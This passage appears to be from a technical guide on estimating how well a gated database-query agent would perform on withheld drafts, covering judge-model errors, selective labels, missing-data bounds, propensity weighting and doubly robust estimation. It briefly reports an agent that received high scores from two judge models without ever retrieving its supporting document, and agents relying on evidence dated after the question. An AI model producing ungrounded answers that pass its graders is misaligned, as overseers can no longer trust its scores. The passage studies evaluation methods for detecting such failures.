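Asking the same judge twice doesn't reveal these mistakes. Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98% of conversations, far more often than it agreed with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues' AI reviewer was less consistent. It assessed 240 queries twice, the second time in a different order and with the possible labels reversed, and changed its verdict on whether the query was really wrong in 7% of cases. Random changes in verdict partly cancel out in an average over 300 drafts, but a consistent bias towards passing doesn't.

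A stronger model helped, but only under some conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people on 74% of Im's conversations and passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im gave it the company's policy document, it caught all 11 but marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. The document had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 mini. An evaluator who adds information to a judge's prompt therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again.

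Judges can also miss that an answer has no evidence behind it. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes an agent whose plausible response received at least 0.85 from each of two leading judge models. The record of its tool calls showed that it had never retrieved the document its answer depended on, and GroundEval, a scoring program that uses fixed rules, gave the response 0. This is a single case, chosen by Flynt, who wrote the program. The zero means that the agent didn't reach the answer in an acceptable way, though the answer may still have been correct.

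GroundEval's rules cover the risk that an agent relies on evidence that wasn't available at the time in question. In one of Flynt's examples, an agent is asked whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave, and it relies on a report from 12 March. Its answer may sound convincing and even match what later happened. An agent in a shadow run two weeks after the original question can make the same mistake if it has access to newer documents. Checking the dates and permissions in the log will reveal the mistake, but a judge that reads only the final answer cannot detect it.

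### Grading live and withheld outputs differently

Companies may mix graders because live answers already have grades from staff or from reference queries, while nobody has time to check the withheld ones, so a model judge grades those.

Suppose 90% of the retailer's executed drafts are correct and it grades them accurately, but it uses a judge for the withheld drafts, of which 40% are correct. The table applies the earlier error-rate formula to three of the judges that Im tested. The third row is the roughest because it uses raw counts and defines failure more narrowly, as a wrong decision about changing the database.

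| Judge | Correct outputs passed | Failed outputs passed | Measured success of withheld drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 30% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy document | 27% | 4% | 13% |

The gate and the drafts are identical in all three rows, but the first judge would make the withheld drafts look better than the executed ones, and the retailer would conclude that its gate was worse than chance. The third judge would make the gate look excellent, since it would seem to have stopped wrong drafts 87% of the time.

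The retailer's own judge may do better than any of these. Im's judges had to assess whole conversations without a reference answer, which is much harder than deciding whether 90 and 90.0 are the same result. Replacing the judge with people doesn't remove the problem if execution match still grades the other group. In Liu and colleagues' study, the experts and the suite agreed on only about three-quarters of the answers.

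A model judge can still help people decide what to check first. Liu and colleagues' AI reviewer flagged 73 questions for a suspected fault in the reference query, and the experts confirmed 55% of them. They confirmed 91% of the flags on which the first two rounds had clearly agreed, but only 10% of those that needed a third round to settle a disagreement. The experts also checked some questions that the reviewer had examined but not flagged, and found faults in 20% of them. If the retailer's analysts looked only at flagged drafts, they would miss such mistakes.

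## Which unexecuted queries are missing from shadow data?

So far the evaluator has had all 300 withheld drafts, a database copy that could run them and a reference query for each. Real shadow data has gaps because requests can drop out at any point between the employee's question and the grade. The missing requests may be very different from the rest.

### From request to grade

If the agent refuses a question outright, there is no draft to grade. The question may not count towards the total either, because many logs only record drafts. Suppose staff had asked 1,050 questions and the agent had refused 50 of them. The retailer would still report a coverage of 70%, although its agent had run a query for only 67% of the questions. Leaving out refusals probably makes the counterfactual score too high, since some of those questions are hard and others have no answer in the database. The score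 could instead be too low if the agent refuses easy questions because of a harmless word.

Some drafts never reach the evaluator because the company deletes them under its privacy rules or doesn't keep data from certain types of account. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT study also left out some traffic. The retailer might delete every question from its legal and personnel teams, along with the resulting drafts. The evaluator can't tell whether these gaps make the estimate too high or too low, because she can't check whether the deleted drafts were better or worse than the others. She can report how many are missing if the company keeps a count by department.

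Other drafts are in the log, but the evaluator can't replay them because they change data or call an outside service. How their absence affects the estimate depends on why the gate withheld them. If the gate was checking for correctness, these drafts probably failed more often than simple look-ups because they had more ways to go wrong, so the estimate is too high without them. If the gate blocks every draft that changes data, many of them may have been correct, and the estimate could be too low.

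Finally, a draft can run and still get no grade because the analyst couldn't write a reference query. This is most likely when the question is vague or the database can't answer it, so the missing drafts are probably worse than average, which would make the estimate too high. Doctors have a similar problem with patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest, because a treatment decision can prevent anyone from learning whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for the patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the others. The retailer could ask an analyst for her best guess about each of these ungraded drafts, but it should report those guesses separately because they come from a different grader.

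### Bail, loans and selective labels

The gate creates the largest gap. It withholds drafts it predicts will fail, so the success rate of the executed drafts is not a valid estimate of theirs. Using the live success rate of 90% for both groups would give a counterfactual score of 90% instead of 75%.

This is known as the *selective labels problem*, after the 2017 paper of that name by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses bail as its main example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, and judges try to release the people who will return. An algorithm's record on released defendants is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

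The figures in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) show how observed outcomes can mislead. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear in court. They set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of those failed to appear. The second rate is lower because 55% of the defendants given bail stayed in jail and couldn't miss their court date. Among those who got out, the rate was 20%. That figure still doesn't show what would have happened if the judges had released everyone without bail, because people who have posted bail have money at stake.

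Selective labels matter most when a new rule, such as a looser gate threshold, would let more cases through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company test whether a model could take over small-loan decisions from its loan officers. The company wanted to know whether it could safely lend to more people, but it had no repayment records for anyone its officers had turned down.

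Lenders call their attempts to use rejected applications *reject inference*. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that tests its credit-scoring model only on customers it has already accepted. The test predicted a default rate of about 1.4% among people the model approved, but the rate among new applicants was 21%. The gap grew as the lender became more selective, so a gate with 30% coverage would probably mislead the retailer more than one with 70%.

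Kozodoi and colleagues also had data from a real lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could see the repayment records of applicants it would normally have rejected. In this data, ignoring the rejected applicants gave a typical error of 3.6 percentage points in the predicted default rate, much smaller than the error of about 20 points in the simulation.

Assuming that every applicant the lender rejected would have defaulted can produce a worse model than ignoring them. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on that assumption, 31% of the applicants it accepted were bad risks, compared with 24% for a model that ignored rejected applicants. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted all 300 withheld drafts as failures.

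### When is a grade missing at random?

The harm from missing grades depends on why they are missing. Let Y be 1 if a draft is correct and 0 if it isn't, let X be everything the log records about the draft, and let A be 1 if the draft has a grade and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose only 200 of the 300 withheld drafts have grades, and 100 of those are correct.

Grades are *missing completely at random* if P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1), meaning every draft had the same chance of being graded. This would hold if the analyst had time to write only 200 reference queries and picked the questions by lottery. The 50% success rate would then differ from the rate for all 300 only by chance.

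Grades are *missing at random* if P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X). The chance of a grade can then differ between kinds of draft, but only in ways the log records. Suppose half of the 300 questions need one table and half need several, and the analyst picks fewer of the second kind for her lottery because she finds them slow.

| | Withheld drafts | Graded | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
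| One table | 150 | 125 | 75 | 60% |
| Several tables | 150 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The 50% is too high because most of the graded drafts are easy. The two kinds are equally common among the withheld drafts, so the evaluator should average 60% and 33%, which gives 47%.

Grades are *missing not at random* if a draft's chance of being graded depends on Y even among drafts that look the same in the log. This would happen if the analyst skipped confusing questions, the agent got those wrong more often, and the log didn't record which questions were confusing. In the running example, 120 of the 300 drafts are correct, so the true rate is 40%. Averaging over the two kinds of question removed only 3 of the 10 percentage points of error, and the other 7 can't be detected from the log.

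*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for selective labels, which are missing at random if the decision depended only on recorded facts, but people often use other facts. Kozodoi and colleagues mention bank staff who turn down an applicant with a court judgment for debt even though the scoring model approved the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only give a range for how well an algorithm would do when judges know more than the recorded data show.

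Users can have the same effect when they choose the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a developer who picks a coding assistant partly based on the project's difficulty. Difficulty also affects whether the assistant's code works, so if the log doesn't record it, a comparison of the assistants' average scores is biased.

The retailer's gate is a simpler case because it is a program. Choe and colleagues show that a classifier's abstentions are missing at random if the test data are independent of its training data, because the classifier doesn't have the right answer when it decides whether to abstain. The same is true of the gate if X includes everything the gate uses. A human reviewer, however, might withhold drafts for a reason that isn't in the log, such as having heard that the stock table is broken this week.

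In addition to grades being missing at random, the evaluator needs *positivity*, which means that every kind of draft has some chance of being graded. The live log fails this condition because the gate never executes a draft that scores below 0.8. Positivity can also fail when experts decide which outcomes become visible, because they can be as rigid as a threshold. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it isn't reasonable in that setting to assume that every case had a real chance of having its outcome observed.

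Shadow runs restore positivity for drafts that the evaluator can replay and grade. If her copy of the database can't handle drafts that change data, none of those drafts get a grade, and reweighting the graded drafts can't make up for that. Positivity is also a problem when evaluating one agent from another agent's log. *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that an agent can write any text, so the logged agent would almost never have written what the new one does.

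One statistical correction for grades that are missing not at random needs a *shadow variable* (the name is unrelated to shadow runs). This is a recorded fact that helps predict whether a draft is correct but has no influence of its own on whether its result is seen. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains that such a fact is hard to find when an automated system made the selection, because a system trying to predict the outcome will use any recorded fact that helps, and that fact then influences which results are seen. Bücker re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application and found no usable shadow variable in either.

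Other methods fill in the missing outcomes with guesses. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that they all rely on assumptions nobody can verify. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement when data are missing not at random, and the lender can't test whether the model was right.

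### How far could the missing grades move the estimate?

The retailer can avoid these assumptions by calculating the worst and best cases. Of the 300 withheld drafts, the evaluator has graded 200 and found 100 correct. The total number correct is therefore between 100, if all the ungraded drafts are wrong, and 200, if they are all correct.

| | All ungraded drafts wrong | All ungraded drafts right |
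|---|---|---|
| Success rate of withheld drafts | 100/300 = 33.3% | 200/300 = 66.7% |
| Counterfactual score | (630 + 100)/1,000 = 73% | (630 + 200)/1,000 = 83% |
| Break-even c/v for the gate | 100/200 = 0.5 | 200/100 = 2 |

The true values of 40% and 75% lie inside these ranges. The range for the counterfactual score is 10 points wide because 10% of all requests have no grade. Without any shadow grades, that range would have been 63% to 93%.

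With these bounds, the retailer can sometimes decide without the missing grades. If a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, the retailer should keep the gate. If it does less than half as much, the retailer should remove the gate. Between those values, the decision depends on the ungraded drafts. Suppose the ratio of harm to good, c/v, is 0.8. Ignoring the ungraded drafts gives a success rate of 50% and a break-even ratio of 1, so the retailer would remove the gate. The true break-even ratio is 0.67, so the retailer should keep the gate.

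D'Amour explains a similar calculation for lending. The uncertain cases are applicants whom the loan officers rejected but the new system would accept. Assuming that they would all default gives one bound on the difference in total cost, and assuming that they would all repay gives the other. The distance between the bounds equals the share of such applicants multiplied by the combined cost of the two kinds of mistake. For the retailer, it is 0.1 × (v + c) per question.

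Knowing why grades are missing can narrow the range for drafts that are hard to replay, whereas grading more of the easy ones doesn't. Suppose the analyst confirms that 25 of the 100 ungraded drafts answer questions for which the database has no data. Those drafts must be wrong, so at most 175 of the 300 can be right. The upper limit on their success rate falls from 66.7% to 58.3%, and the upper limit on the counterfactual score from 83% to 80.5%.

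Narrowing the range usually requires an assumption. The evaluator might assume that the ungraded drafts are no better than the graded ones, which would cap the success rate at 50%. That seems reasonable if most of the ungraded drafts involve vague questions, but not if the gate blocks good drafts just because they change data. She should also report the range without the assumption.

### Faults in the sample

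Even if the evaluator could grade any draft, she might choose a misleading set. Companies often start with flagged cases, such as those that staff complained about, because these cases are more likely to reveal faults. Suppose 60 of the 300 withheld drafts are flagged, and 12 of the flagged drafts and 108 of the other 240 are correct. If she grades all 60 flagged drafts and a random 60 of the rest, she should expect about 39 correct out of 120, or 32.5%. This is lower than the true rate of 40% because flagged drafts make up half of her sample but only a fifth of the withheld drafts.

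The same thing happens if she pools executed and withheld drafts in the wrong proportions. With 350 executed drafts and all 300 withheld ones, the success rate would be about 67% instead of 75%. Kozodoi and colleagues found that their evaluation method needed a sample with the same ratio of accepted to rejected applicants as the population it was meant to describe.

Retries can also distort the rate. An employee who gets no answer may rephrase her question several times, and each attempt adds a draft to the log. Suppose 80 employees ask once and 40 of them get a correct draft, while another 20 employees ask four times each and never get one. Only 25% of the 160 drafts are correct, but 40% of the 100 requests produced a correct one. The retailer probably cares more about requests, so the evaluator should group attempts at the same request before counting. She also has to decide whether a request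 counts as a success if any of its drafts is correct or only if the first one is.

Several drafts may also come from one conversation. If the agent misunderstands which warehouse a manager means, it may get all five of her questions wrong. Treating those as five independent failures makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With m drafts per conversation and a correlation of r between the grades of any two of them, the variance grows by a factor of

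1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 60 conversations of five drafts each and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The 300 drafts then carry as much information as 136 independent ones. The margin of error on a 40% success rate rises from about 5.5 points to about 8.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, measured a similar effect when they tested a method for choosing which model handles each kind of work. The 95% interval for the method's improvement in average benchmark score was 1.3 to 1.9 points when they resampled individual requests, and 0.8 to 4.1 points when they resampled whole sections of the benchmark. The wider interval is rough because there were only five sections, but it accounts for the similarity between requests in the same section.

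Shadow data also lacks the follow-up questions a manager would have asked after seeing a withheld draft, because what she asks next depends on the previous answer. Wider intervals don't fix this. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their method to single exchanges for a related reason. Over several rounds, a user's unrecorded preferences can influence what the model writes.

Old traffic may not represent the queries an agent will receive later. Staff ask about different products in December than in March, and after a few months of refusals they may have stopped asking the questions that the gate usually blocks. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend taking accepted and rejected cases from the same period. If the evaluator compares December's withheld drafts with March's executed ones, part of the difference may be seasonal.

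### When two biases cancel

An evaluator who discovers that her sample is biased will naturally want to correct it. That can lead to a worse decision if the grader is biased too. Khosravi and Huo split a model's average score in the log into three parts:

logged score = true quality + selection gap + grader gap.

The selection gap is the boost or penalty to a model's score because a router sent it easier or harder requests than average. The grader gap is how far the grader overrates or underrates the model's work. Running a random sample of requests on every model removes the selection gap, but the grader gap remains however many requests the evaluator runs.

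Suppose the retailer has a router and two agents. The router sends agent A the easier questions, and the grader scores agent B too high.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Selection gap | +5 | 0 |
| Grader gap | 0 | +8 |
| Logged score | 65% | 63% |
| Score after removing the selection gap | 60% | 63% |

Agent A is better, and it scores higher on the raw log. After the evaluator removes the selection gap, B scores higher, and a retailer that chose B on that basis would get five fewer correct answers in every hundred.

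Khosravi and Huo found what looks like this effect in the log of a video app, where they could compare a convenient score (whether the user clicked) with the outcome they cared about (whether the user liked the video). They used groups of videos in place of models. For each kind of request, they used several methods to pick a group and counted how many fewer likes each choice got than the best group.

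| Basis for the choice | Likes lost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Clicks in the raw log | 1.76 |
| Khosravi and Huo's method | 1.57 |
| The most-used group | 1.94 |
| Clicks with all selection bias removed | 2.01 |

Their method reruns a limited number of randomly chosen requests and uses the results to make one correction per model, so it removes only part of the selection bias. Removing all of it increased the loss to 2.01. According to Khosravi and Huo, the router and the click score favoured different groups, so their biases partly cancelled until the full correction removed one of them.

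The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The raw log's figure has a standard error of 0.14, so its advantage over the full repair could be chance, although the advantage of Khosravi and Huo's method is too large to be chance. Cancellation also can't fully explain the result. In a part of the log where the app had shown videos at random, there was no selection bias to cancel anything, yet the raw log still lost fewer likes per 1,000 requests than the full repair (1.49 versus 2.02).

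On a benchmark of real language models with a deliberately distorted grader, the biases did not cancel in this way. Choosing models from the raw log lost 4.7 points of quality, Khosravi and Huo's method lost 3.4, and removing all the selection bias lost only 0.3. The retailer can't tell from its log whether its own biases cancel. To find out, it has to measure both how the grader treats each agent and which questions each agent received.

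## How can the biases be measured and corrected?

Each correction method removes only one kind of error, so the retailer's evaluator first has to work out which kind she is dealing with.

| Problem | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The graded drafts aren't typical of the withheld ones | Weight each grade by the draft's chance of being graded | A known chance above zero for every draft |
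| A vendor hides the withheld drafts | Doubly robust estimation | A gate that sometimes lets every kind of draft through |
| The shadow run may differ from a live run | Run a random few withheld drafts live | Mistakes the company can tolerate |
| The grader makes mistakes | Have people regrade a random sample | People who grade better than the grader |
| Nobody can run the draft | Ask experts what would have happened | Experts whose errors are small or measurable |

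### Weighting by known sampling rates

Suppose the evaluator can grade only some of the 300 withheld drafts. She sorts them into 100 low-risk and 200 high-risk drafts. Unknown to her, 80 of the low-risk drafts and 40 of the high-risk drafts are correct. Because the high-risk drafts worry her more, she grades a random 50% of them and 10% of the low-risk drafts.

| | Drafts | Graded | Correct in the sample | Correct ÷ sampling rate |
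|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8 / 0.1 = 80 |
| High-risk | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20 / 0.5 = 40 |
| Total | 300 | 110 | 28 | 120 |

The raw success rate is 28 out of 110, or 25.5%, which is far too low because the sample is mostly high-risk drafts. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives 120 out of 300, or 40%, which is the true rate. (A real sample would rarely match the two groups this neatly.)

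The probability that she grades a particular draft is its *propensity*, and the method is *inverse-propensity weighting*. If draft i has propensity eᵢ and grade Yᵢ, the estimate for N drafts is

(1/N) × the sum of Yᵢ / eᵢ over the graded drafts.

A draft with a propensity of 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of entering the sum, and its grade is multiplied by ten if it does, so on average it contributes its own grade.

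The evaluator should record the propensity when she draws the sample, since a later estimate may be wrong. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper on an agent that chooses among eleven business tools, Li (2026) had the software log the exact probability of every choice. If a tool had no chance of being chosen, Li reported the value of any policy that would use it as unknown instead of predicting that value.

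The same weights can estimate how a different gate would have performed. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, did this for advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They distinguish replaying a log from reweighting it. Replay requires knowing how every step between the change and the result works. A shadow run meets that requirement if the copy of the database is faithful, but nobody can replay whether a user would have clicked on an advertisement. Reweighting uses the clicks that did happen, and counts each one according to how much more or less often the new system would have made the same decision:

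estimate = (1/n) × the sum of yᵢ × P\*(decision i) / P(decision i).

Here yᵢ is the logged outcome, P is the old system's probability of making the logged decision, and P\* is the new system's. If the old gate ran a certain kind of draft 10% of the time and the new one would run it 50% of the time, each logged success counts as five. The old system must have made some decisions at random, or P would be zero for the decisions missing from the log. Bottou and colleagues therefore randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed for a prominent place on the page.

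### Small propensities make noisy estimates

Ten low-risk drafts represent 100 in the evaluator's sample. If she had found seven of the ten correct instead of eight, her estimate would have been 3.3 points lower. Her margin of error is about 9 points either side, compared with 7 for a simple random sample of 110 drafts and 6 if she had graded 37% of each group. Grading more high-risk drafts makes her estimate for that group more precise but her overall estimate less precise.

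With a 1% sampling rate for low-risk drafts, she would grade just one. If it were correct, it would count as 100 correct drafts and the estimate would be 47%. If it were wrong, the estimate would be 13%. The estimates would still average out to the true 40%, but any single one would be about 7 points too high or 27 points too low.

Li reports the *effective sample size* alongside each estimate, and a low value is a useful warning sign. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the original sample it is 300² / (10 × 10² + 100 × 2²), or about 64, so the 110 grades give roughly as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones. With 1% sampling it falls below 9.

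Bottou and colleagues deal with extreme weights by *clipping*, which means dropping any case whose weight exceeds a limit. They then widen the estimate to allow for whatever the dropped cases could have contributed. In the 1% example, the evaluator would drop the single low-risk draft. The high-risk drafts contribute 40 correct answers and the low-risk ones could contribute from 0 to 100, so the success rate is between 13% and 47%. This range doesn't yet allow for sampling error among the high-risk drafts.

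By separating the two kinds of uncertainty, she can decide what to do next. If most of it comes from sampling error, she should collect more data in the same way. Here, most of it comes from dropped cases, so she has to change the sampling rates.

Sometimes the retailer needs only the difference between two gates, which can be easier to estimate than either gate's own success rate. Suppose it compares thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, and both would let through the same 20 drafts that nobody can grade. Those drafts add the same unknown amount to both totals, so they cancel out. Li tested this idea in five runs where the log contained no uses of certain tools. In all five, Li could measure the difference between the old policy and a new one that copied it wherever data was missing, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm that the new policy was better.

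### When the withheld drafts are hidden

So far the evaluator has chosen which drafts to grade. If a vendor runs the agent and hides every draft its gate withholds, the gate makes that choice for her. This is the problem that Choe and colleagues set out to solve. Their estimator uses five quantities:

- X is what the evaluator knows about a request.
- R is 1 if the agent withholds its output and 0 if it reveals it.
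- S is the score that the output gets, or would have got if the agent had revealed it.
- a(X) is the probability that the agent withholds its output on a request like X.
- m(X) is the average score of revealed outputs on requests like X.

The visible data determine the counterfactual score under the two conditions from the previous section. Scores must be missing at random given X, and positivity must hold, which here requires a number ε above zero such that

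a(X) ≤ 1 − ε for every X.

In other words, the agent must have at least an ε chance of revealing its output, whatever the request.

The retailer's fixed threshold violates positivity, because a(X) is 1 for every draft that scores below 0.8, which leaves no data for estimating m(X) on those drafts. No statistical method can estimate it without assuming something about how the hidden drafts resemble the visible ones.

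If both conditions hold, there are two obvious ways to estimate the score. The evaluator can predict the score of every request with m(X) and average the predictions, or she can weight each revealed score by 1/(1 − a(X)). Choe and colleagues combine them in a *doubly robust* estimator, which is the average over all requests of

m(X) + (1 − R)/(1 − a(X)) × (S − m(X)).

The first term is the prediction. The second is the prediction's error, weighted to represent similar hidden outputs. It applies only to revealed outputs, because 1 − R is zero for hidden ones.

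If an agent receives 100 requests, half easy and half hard, and reveals 40 of the easy outputs (36 correct) and 10 of the hard ones (5 correct), its selective accuracy is 41/50, or 82%. Hard requests make up half of the total but only a fifth of the revealed outputs, so the counterfactual score weights the two groups equally and averages 90% and 50% to get 70%.

Now suppose the evaluator's prediction model is wrong and gives every request a 90% chance of success. The first term averages 90%. The easy outputs match the prediction, so they need no correction. The model predicted nine successes among the ten hard outputs, but only five succeeded. Each hard output represents five requests, so the correction is −4 × 5 = −20 successes per 100 requests, which lowers the estimate to 70%.

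The estimate is also 70% if m(X) is right and a(X) is wrong, because the misses then average zero however she weights them. If both are wrong, the method fails. An evaluator who predicts 90% for everything and believes the agent reveals half of each group gets 82%, the same as with no correction. Choe and colleagues show that the bias is at most the error in a(X) times the error in m(X), divided by ε. Two fairly good models can therefore give a very good estimate, but a small ε magnifies the remaining error.

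### Testing the doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues first tried their method on the two simulated classifiers described earlier, whose counterfactual scores differ by about 12 points. The classifiers sorted 2,000 random points into two groups, and 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Each classifier withheld its answer 80% of the time near its own dividing line and 20% of the time elsewhere.

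The study repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference, which should happen 5% of the time. It also varied the statistical models that estimated a(X) and m(X).

| Models used for a(X) and m(X) | Prediction only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 64% | 14% | 5% |
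| Blend of several flexible models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

Prediction alone gave narrow intervals that missed the true value. Weighting with the blended models was reliable, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones (0.12 versus 0.06). The doubly robust method tolerates one bad model but not two, so it failed completely with linear models, which couldn't represent the curved patterns in either a(X) or m(X).

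Choe and colleagues also varied ε and found that the intervals stayed reliable down to an ε of 0.2 but missed too often below that. An agent that reveals one in ten of its doubtful outputs satisfies the positivity condition, but in this test that rate was too low for reliable intervals.

The second experiment used 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a public collection with 100 categories. The researchers had access to the hidden predictions and could check the answers. The scoring rewarded accurate probabilities as well as correct labels.

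| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two kinds of random abstention | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same kind of random abstention | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true value, though the last one barely does. The first result shouldn't reassure anyone using a fixed threshold, because that comparison violates positivity. Choe and colleagues explain that the interval still contained the true value because the two versions withheld similar images and happened to score about equally well on them. An evaluator who couldn't see the hidden predictions wouldn't have known that.

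They propose a policy solution for fixed gates. A regulator or customer could require vendors to reveal a random share of the outputs they would normally withhold, at a rate both sides agree on. If the retailer bought its agent from such a vendor, the vendor could hand over the text of a random 20% of withheld drafts for shadow grading. None of those drafts would have to run live, and the vendor could keep the rest secret.

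### Running a few withheld drafts live

The retailer can also randomize its own gate. Suppose it picks 100 withheld drafts at random over several months and runs them as if the gate had approved them. Staff see the results, the agent can retry failed queries, and the live grader scores what happens. The evaluator also grades the same 100 drafts in shadow, however long the reference queries take to write.

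This checks both the replay and the selection of drafts. Suppose her earlier shadow estimate was 50%, based on the 200 easiest-to-grade drafts, and the lottery drafts come out as follows.

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier shadow estimate, convenient drafts | 50% |
| Shadow grades, lottery drafts | 40% |
| Live grades, lottery drafts | 50% |

The earlier estimate matches the live rate only by luck, because two opposite biases happen to cancel. The first two rows differ because the convenient drafts were easier than average. The last two differ because the shadow run was harsher than real use, perhaps because it gave the agent only one attempt. If she fixed the shadow run but kept the convenient sample, her estimate would become too high.

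The difference between live and shadow grades can be estimated more precisely than the live success rate, because both grades come from the same drafts. If 10 of 100 drafts fail in shadow but succeed live, and none do the reverse, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 10 points for the live success rate. Replaying drafts that the gate approved takes fewer resources, but it can't reveal problems that affect only withheld drafts.

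Half of the 100 lottery drafts give wrong answers, so the experiment does the retailer a net harm of 50c − 50v, where c is the harm from a wrong answer and v is the benefit of a right one. The net harm is zero if c = v and equals the benefit of 150 right answers if c = 4v. The retailer might well accept that harm to avoid running the wrong gate for years.

Running withheld drafts at random is harder to justify when a single mistake could do lasting damage. If 1% of the drafts would delete customer records, running 100 of them has a 63% chance of deleting some. The objection is stronger in medicine. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, point out that testing a treatment program live would mean having doctors follow its recommendations on real patients. A company shouldn't run drafts at random if it couldn't defend the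 worst result to the person harmed.

The retailer may still be able to randomise part of its traffic. Li's agent checks permissions and explores only among the permitted calls, so the experiment never overrides a hard prohibition. The retailer could likewise limit its lottery to drafts that only read data. It could also vary its threshold at random between 0.7 and 0.8, much as Bottou and colleagues varied the minimum score for advertisements. Either way, the excluded drafts have a propensity of zero, so the results can't be extended to them without further assumptions.

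### Combining a large log with a small experiment

Since live experiments have to stay small, it is tempting to add the much larger ordinary log. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to do this when users choose their own model and the log doesn't record all their reasons. They use three sources of data, each with its own job:

- An offline simulator reruns every model on the same inputs to show what each would have written.
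- A small experiment assigns models at random and records how users rate the outputs.
- The large log adds more rated outputs, but from users who chose their own model.

Let r(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment for output m on input x, where m is a piece of text, not the prediction m(X) above. The value of model a on input x is the average of r(x, m) over the outputs that the simulator produces for that model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this gives the right answer from the simulator and experiment alone. The log can only make the estimate less noisy.

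The proof assumes that the simulator behaves like the live model, that the experiment covers the kinds of output the simulator produces, and that a rating means the same thing in every source. It also assumes that the output depends only on the recorded input and chance, not on unrecorded facts about the user.

For the retailer, the shadow runs are the simulator and the lottery is the experiment. The design would help most if the retailer measures success by staff satisfaction, which a shadow run can't observe. The retailer could use the lottery to learn how staff react to different results, then predict how they would have reacted to the shadow results of drafts nobody saw. Learning from the 700 executed drafts alone would be riskier, because the gate selected them.

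Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the three sources, from ignoring the log to relying on it entirely. In one test, 20 models summarised 48 news articles, and each method recommended a model for articles it hadn't seen. The figures show how far the recommended models' quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below that of the best model for each article.

| Logged results | Randomised results | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
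|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised results and made no clear difference when there were 200, but these numbers are noisy. The "experiment only" method ignores the log, so the difference between its two values, 0.0170 and 0.0140, should be due to chance, and that difference is about as large as the benefit of the log.

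A second test used fixes for software bugs. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each fix, such as its size and how closely it focused on the reported problem. This method was among the best when the score rewarded those features, but fell behind when the score mostly rewarded fixing the bug. The features an evaluator learns from a log can therefore be the wrong ones for predicting the score. Both tests used real model outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis created artificial logs and experiments by resampling those outputs, so the method hasn't yet been tested on a real log with real hidden reasons behind the recorded choices.

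Their results also show that a doubly robust correction can make estimates less accurate. When they estimated each model's average quality, the correction reduced the typical error of the log-only method from 0.048 to 0.039, but it nearly doubled the error of the experiment-only method, from 0.084 to 0.161. The log-only predictions were biased enough for the correction to help, but the experiment-only predictions had little bias to remove, so the correction mostly added noise from a small sample.

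Li found a similar pattern with business tools. In a simple setting, predictions alone had an average error of 0.014, while the doubly robust estimate had an error of 0.027. When conditions changed so that more information was outdated and more services failed, predictions alone had an error of 0.095, compared with 0.023 for the doubly robust estimate. The correction therefore reduces precision somewhat when the predictions are good, but prevents a large error when they aren't.

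### Auditing the grader

None of these methods corrects a grader that passes wrong answers. For that, people have to regrade some of its work.

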